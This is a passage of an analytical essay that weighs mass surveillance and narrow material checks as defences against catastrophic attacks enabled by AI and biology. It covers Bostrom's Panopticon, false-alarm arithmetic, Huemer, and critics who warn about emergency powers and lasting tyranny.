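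Supporters can answer that nuclear deterrence was never certain either, and that a government might hold back even if it thought an attack on its project was only fairly likely. This is plausible for a huge, visible project that plainly aims at dominance, but less so for several competing companies that improve their models every few months, each time by too little to justify an attack.

Sabotage and treaties both depend on knowing what a rival is building early enough to respond. A government that wanted others not to sabotage its data centres would have a strong reason to let inspectors into them, which is much of what a treaty would require.

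## Whether the controls would be worse than the danger

Under a treaty on AI, inspectors would go into data centres, but to stop every lone actor, a government might have to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines how it might do so in his "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design that let one guard see into every cell.

In the surveillance system Bostrom describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs analyze the video and sound to identify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate body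 parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways someone could use such a system.

He writes that governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is a price that would make the system affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost today. He thinks the system might save money at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

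No past police state could watch people this closely. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, and still could not listen to everyone at once. AI removes that limit because it can monitor conversations without a person listening to each one.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 people worldwide. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them finds 7,920. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 8 million harmless people. Although the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of the population correctly, only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is dangerous.

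How much this matters depends on what happens to those people. If an officer spent an hour on each of them once a year, about 5,000 officers could do the work. If the detector flagged 8 million people every day, the same checks would take about 1.8 million officers. Arresting people would do far more harm than checking them. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Arresting everyone this detector flagged would jail about a thousand, and to reduce that to a hundred, the detector would have to flag only one harmless person in 10,000.

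A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would leave about 8,000 harmless people and 7,840 dangerous ones under suspicion. But the mistakes would often be related, since both tests might flag a harmless microbiologist or crime novelist.

Adding the second test would also raise the number of dangerous people missed from 80 to 159. In Bostrom's example of a new weapon, devastating civilization might take 1,200 successful attackers, or 120, 12, two or just one. If everyone missed went on to succeed, 80 people would be enough in three of these five cases, and 159 in four. Surveillance that is 99 per cent reliable therefore gives the least protection against the most destructive weapons.

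### Watching a material instead of a population

The figures change if an attack requires a rare material. Suppose a million people buy it each year, and 1,000 of the 8,000 dangerous people try to. The seller uses the same detector on its customers, and nobody watches anyone else.

| | Everyone | Buyers of the material |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 8 billion | 1 million |
| Dangerous people among them | 8,000 | 1,000 |
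| Dangerous people flagged | 7,920 | 990 |
| Harmless people flagged | About 8 million | 999 |

Now half of the people flagged are dangerous, because attackers have to buy the material and most other people never do. The other 7,000 dangerous people can't attack without it. Even if buyers were no more dangerous than anyone else, the check would flag only about 1,000 harmless people a year instead of 8 million.

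A false alarm also does less damage here, since a supplier can hold an order while it makes a phone call. Bostrom mentions a similar policy of keeping people who are only weakly suspected away from dangerous equipment instead of locking them up. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so laboratories would not need their own machines.

He points out two gaps in existing controls on biology. The United States vets laboratory staff who handle dangerous germs, but someone who fails the check can look for a country with laxer rules. The rules also focus on samples of organisms, while the danger increasingly comes from information and technology. No checkpoint would work in his "easy nukes" scenario, because the ingredients are everywhere.

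### A libertarian's challenge

The philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian who thinks society could do without a state. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he set out what he considered the strongest argument against his own view. He admits he chose the title to attract readers. He defends only "a pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps, censorship or the abolition of private property.

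Huemer argues that freedom has until now made societies better off in almost every way. Free societies have more crime, but a criminal could kill at most a few thousand people. Technology keeps letting people do more good or harm with less money, time and skill. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything with few resources. Among eight billion people someone will want to, so Huemer expects humanity to die out the day after that becomes possible.

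Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but there may be too many to foresee. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that when the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles. The third response is to monitor everyone constantly, especially government officials. Huemer also lists a fourth option, "a better alternative", which he leaves blank for readers to fill in.

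Huemer's essay is therefore closer to a challenge than a recommendation, and it did not change his view of government. In July 2026, in the newsletter he writes with Fileva, he was still explaining how a society could have law, order and defence without a government.

Huemer's argument depends on destructive power growing faster than every defence until one person can kill everyone. He is probably also wrong about the timing. In an essay quoted by Axios, Amodei wrote that he would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, though he sees a serious risk of a major one within a few years. A few years would be enough to build some defences.

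One of Huemer's readers objected that states have been better than anyone else at destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves open how to stop a crazed individual. He is right, but the danger from states still counts against any remedy that strengthens them. Watching the officials who run the controls does not completely solve the problem, because the watchers are people too. If a million officials ran the system and one person in a million wanted to destroy everything, the system would employ one such person on average.

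### Who decides which risks to take

Huemer estimates that humanity could have 100 trillion future lives. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be 100 million lives, which seems to justify almost any precaution. The expected loss would be equally large if constant surveillance had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a permanent tyranny that made all those lives worthless. The calculation therefore can't show whether surveillance is justified unless someone knows which of the two tiny probabilities is larger.

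Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticize this kind of reasoning in research on existential risk. They compare it to a man giving his wallet to a stranger who claims to be a wizard and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The man does not believe the stranger, but the reward is so large that even a minute chance of receiving it outweighs the loss of his wallet. In their view, putting numbers on such chances can make a researcher's personal values look objective.

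Critics of Bostrom's surveillance proposal point out that it appeals to some people and appalls others, and that an authoritarian state might take it over. They therefore ask who gets to make such recommendations and who gets to choose between them. Some readers take the proposal as speculation about a hypothetical world, but the critics reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a talk with more than 2.5 million views. His paper states his conditions clearly, but a government looking for an excuse could easily ignore them.

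Cremer and Kemp also ask why people who blame new technology for most of the danger so rarely propose stopping it. Unlike the Panopticon, which would affect everyone, a ban on one kind of research would affect only some laboratories. They point to a 1976 convention against using the weather as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed further research. But as with mirror bacteria, hardly anyone stood to profit from the technology.

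### A tyranny that nobody could end

Tyrannies have usually ended because people rebelled, soldiers refused to fire, rivals within the regime took over or foreign armies invaded. Constant surveillance could expose a rebellion or coup before it began. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could follow illegal orders that trained soldiers might refuse. A world government would face no foreign armies. Together these changes might make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe.

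Bostrom acknowledges this danger but leaves a full treatment of it to others. A world government guided by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Surveillance could do harm even without a dictator. People who believe everything they say is recorded may become bland and cautious, and those with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide among strangers.

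His argument also sets few conditions on who would be in charge. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Most people outside that country would probably want to know much more about it before accepting such an arrangement.

A government can learn a great deal about its citizens without freedom tags. Amodei says that American agencies can buy information that people have given to private companies, and that AI could use it to infer people's innermost thoughts. He would close that loophole. Amodei, who heads a company that already decides who may use some of its models, also thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very powerful AI.

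### Emergency powers

Controls that start out modest may expand. In an essay summarized in CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), Kemp argues that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2022) offers some statistical support. It found that after natural disasters, basic human rights suffer more where governments can declare an emergency more easily. Disasters of similar severity also killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government greater emergency powers. The researchers had not expected this, and they suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext. This evidence is limited, however, because countries differ in many other ways and natural disasters, unlike attacks, have no culprit for the police to look for.

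Kapoor and Narayanan fear a similar expansion if governments try to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government measure "extraordinary" to the degree that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They think the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger the case for it should be.

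Controls on nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to keep growing because AI has no scarce material like uranium for governments to control, so people would soon get around each restriction and governments would need another. Governments would start with the best closed models, then have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps where researchers could travel. The next powerful digital technology would lead to the same demands for control. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

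Their other cautionary example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. To stop criminals from using it to hide from the police, the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so keeping the original policy would have made ordinary people easier to rob.

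The same history is also evidence that a free country can reverse a control. The White House order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026 had all three features of an extraordinary measure, and the government lifted it within three weeks. But Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance, which still exists. One likely reason for the difference is that the restrictions on encryption and on Anthropic cost large companies money, so they had powerful opponents. Secret surveillance of scattered individuals has fewer opponents, because most of the people watched never learn about it.

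### Could surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen finds the Panopticon repellent and doubts that any benefit would be worth it. He still thinks the idea shouldn't be dismissed reflexively, and asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would detect and stop catastrophic acts while leaving people at least as free as they are today and able to pursue most science. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

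Nielsen is optimistic partly because few ways of organizing surveillance have been tried. Most surveillance agencies have existed to protect a regime, with little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Nielsen also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet has done him surprisingly little harm. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Apple cannot arrest him, while the Panopticon would combine Apple's knowledge with the power of the police.

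Bostrom proposes a more specific safeguard called "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In another version, the software sends a suspicious video, without names, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten think it needs investigation.

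Suppose that three bodies must all approve any request to use the system, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the hands of people who would abuse it. If those chances are independent, the risk of all three falling is one in 1,000. If one president appoints the heads of all three, the risk may be close to one in ten. Requiring three approvals could also block justified requests in real emergencies. If each body wrongly refused 5 per cent of them, again independently, the three together would block about 14 per cent.

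Courts and legislatures could hold some of these powers. Amodei suggests that a court or legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive to get approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways. These measures would make abuse harder and more visible, but a later government could repeal them, and Nielsen's sketch does not explain how to prevent that.

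Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of the system. A narrow check, such as one on DNA orders, is safer in this respect because a future dictator would gain little from a list of people who have ordered DNA.

### What an attack would do to liberty

Refusing all controls might not protect freedom either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and within seven weeks the United States had passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. An attack that killed a million people would probably frighten politicians and voters into supporting much harsher laws. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

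Bostrom uses this possibility to defend early action, arguing that a careful system built in a calm period might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. This is plausible for checks on laboratories and suppliers but less convincing for the Panopticon, because a panicking government could take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion about timing from the opposite side of the debate. They write that governments can invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. People who fear surveillance therefore also have a reason to want screened DNA orders, clean air and well-defended hospitals, since each makes it less likely that a disaster will frighten voters into accepting harsher measures.

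### What each side would have to show

A control is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by r, and that the catastrophe would kill D people. The control costs C dollars a year, and society will pay v dollars to save one life. It also adds a yearly chance a of a tyranny as bad as T deaths. The control is justified if

rD > C/v + aT.

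The table shows the minimum amount by which the yearly chance of an attack would have to fall to justify the cost. It leaves out tyranny for now and sets v at $1 million, well below the figure American agencies use for their own citizens. The $1 billion cost of a narrow check is an invented figure.

| | Attack kills 1 million | Attack kills 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Check on one rare material, $1 billion a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
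| High-tech Panopticon, $1.12 trillion a year | Never justified | About 1 in 1,100 |

On these figures, the Panopticon would not be worth building even if it prevented an attack every year that would have killed a million people. If the threat were a weapon that would kill everyone alive, the system would have to remove a yearly chance of about 1 in 7,000 that the weapon would be used. If lower crime paid for the system, as Bostrom thinks it might, only the danger of tyranny would count against it. Someone who considers a lasting world tyranny as bad as 1.2 billion deaths should then accept the system only if it prevents more catastrophes of that size than it creates tyrannies.

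Forecasts give a rough idea of how demanding this is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance of one by 2100 at about 9 per cent, and experts put it at 20 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chances are about one in 800 and one in 350. If each catastrophe killed 1.2 billion people, the Panopticon would have to remove about three-quarters of the first risk, or a third of the second, to justify its price. Both figures include wars and natural pandemics, which freedom tags would do little to prevent, but the forecasts predate today's AI models, so the danger from lone actors may now be greater than the forecasters thought.

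Opponents of a narrow check have a hard case to make. If the worst attack could kill 1.2 billion people, they have to show that the check would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by less than about one in a million, or that the check itself would do serious harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why such tiny probabilities deserve suspicion. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. The same reasoning applies to claims that the danger of permanent tyranny is negligible.

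Supporters of universal surveillance have to justify it by the danger that remains after cheaper measures. If narrow checks and better defences cut the yearly chance of losing 1.2 billion people from one in 500 to one in 5,000, universal surveillance could remove at most the remaining one-in-5,000 chance, which is too little to justify its cost of $1.12 trillion a year. Its supporters would need evidence of a weapon that could kill that many people, that one person could make from materials nobody can track, and that no defence could stop in time. There is no public evidence that such a weapon exists.
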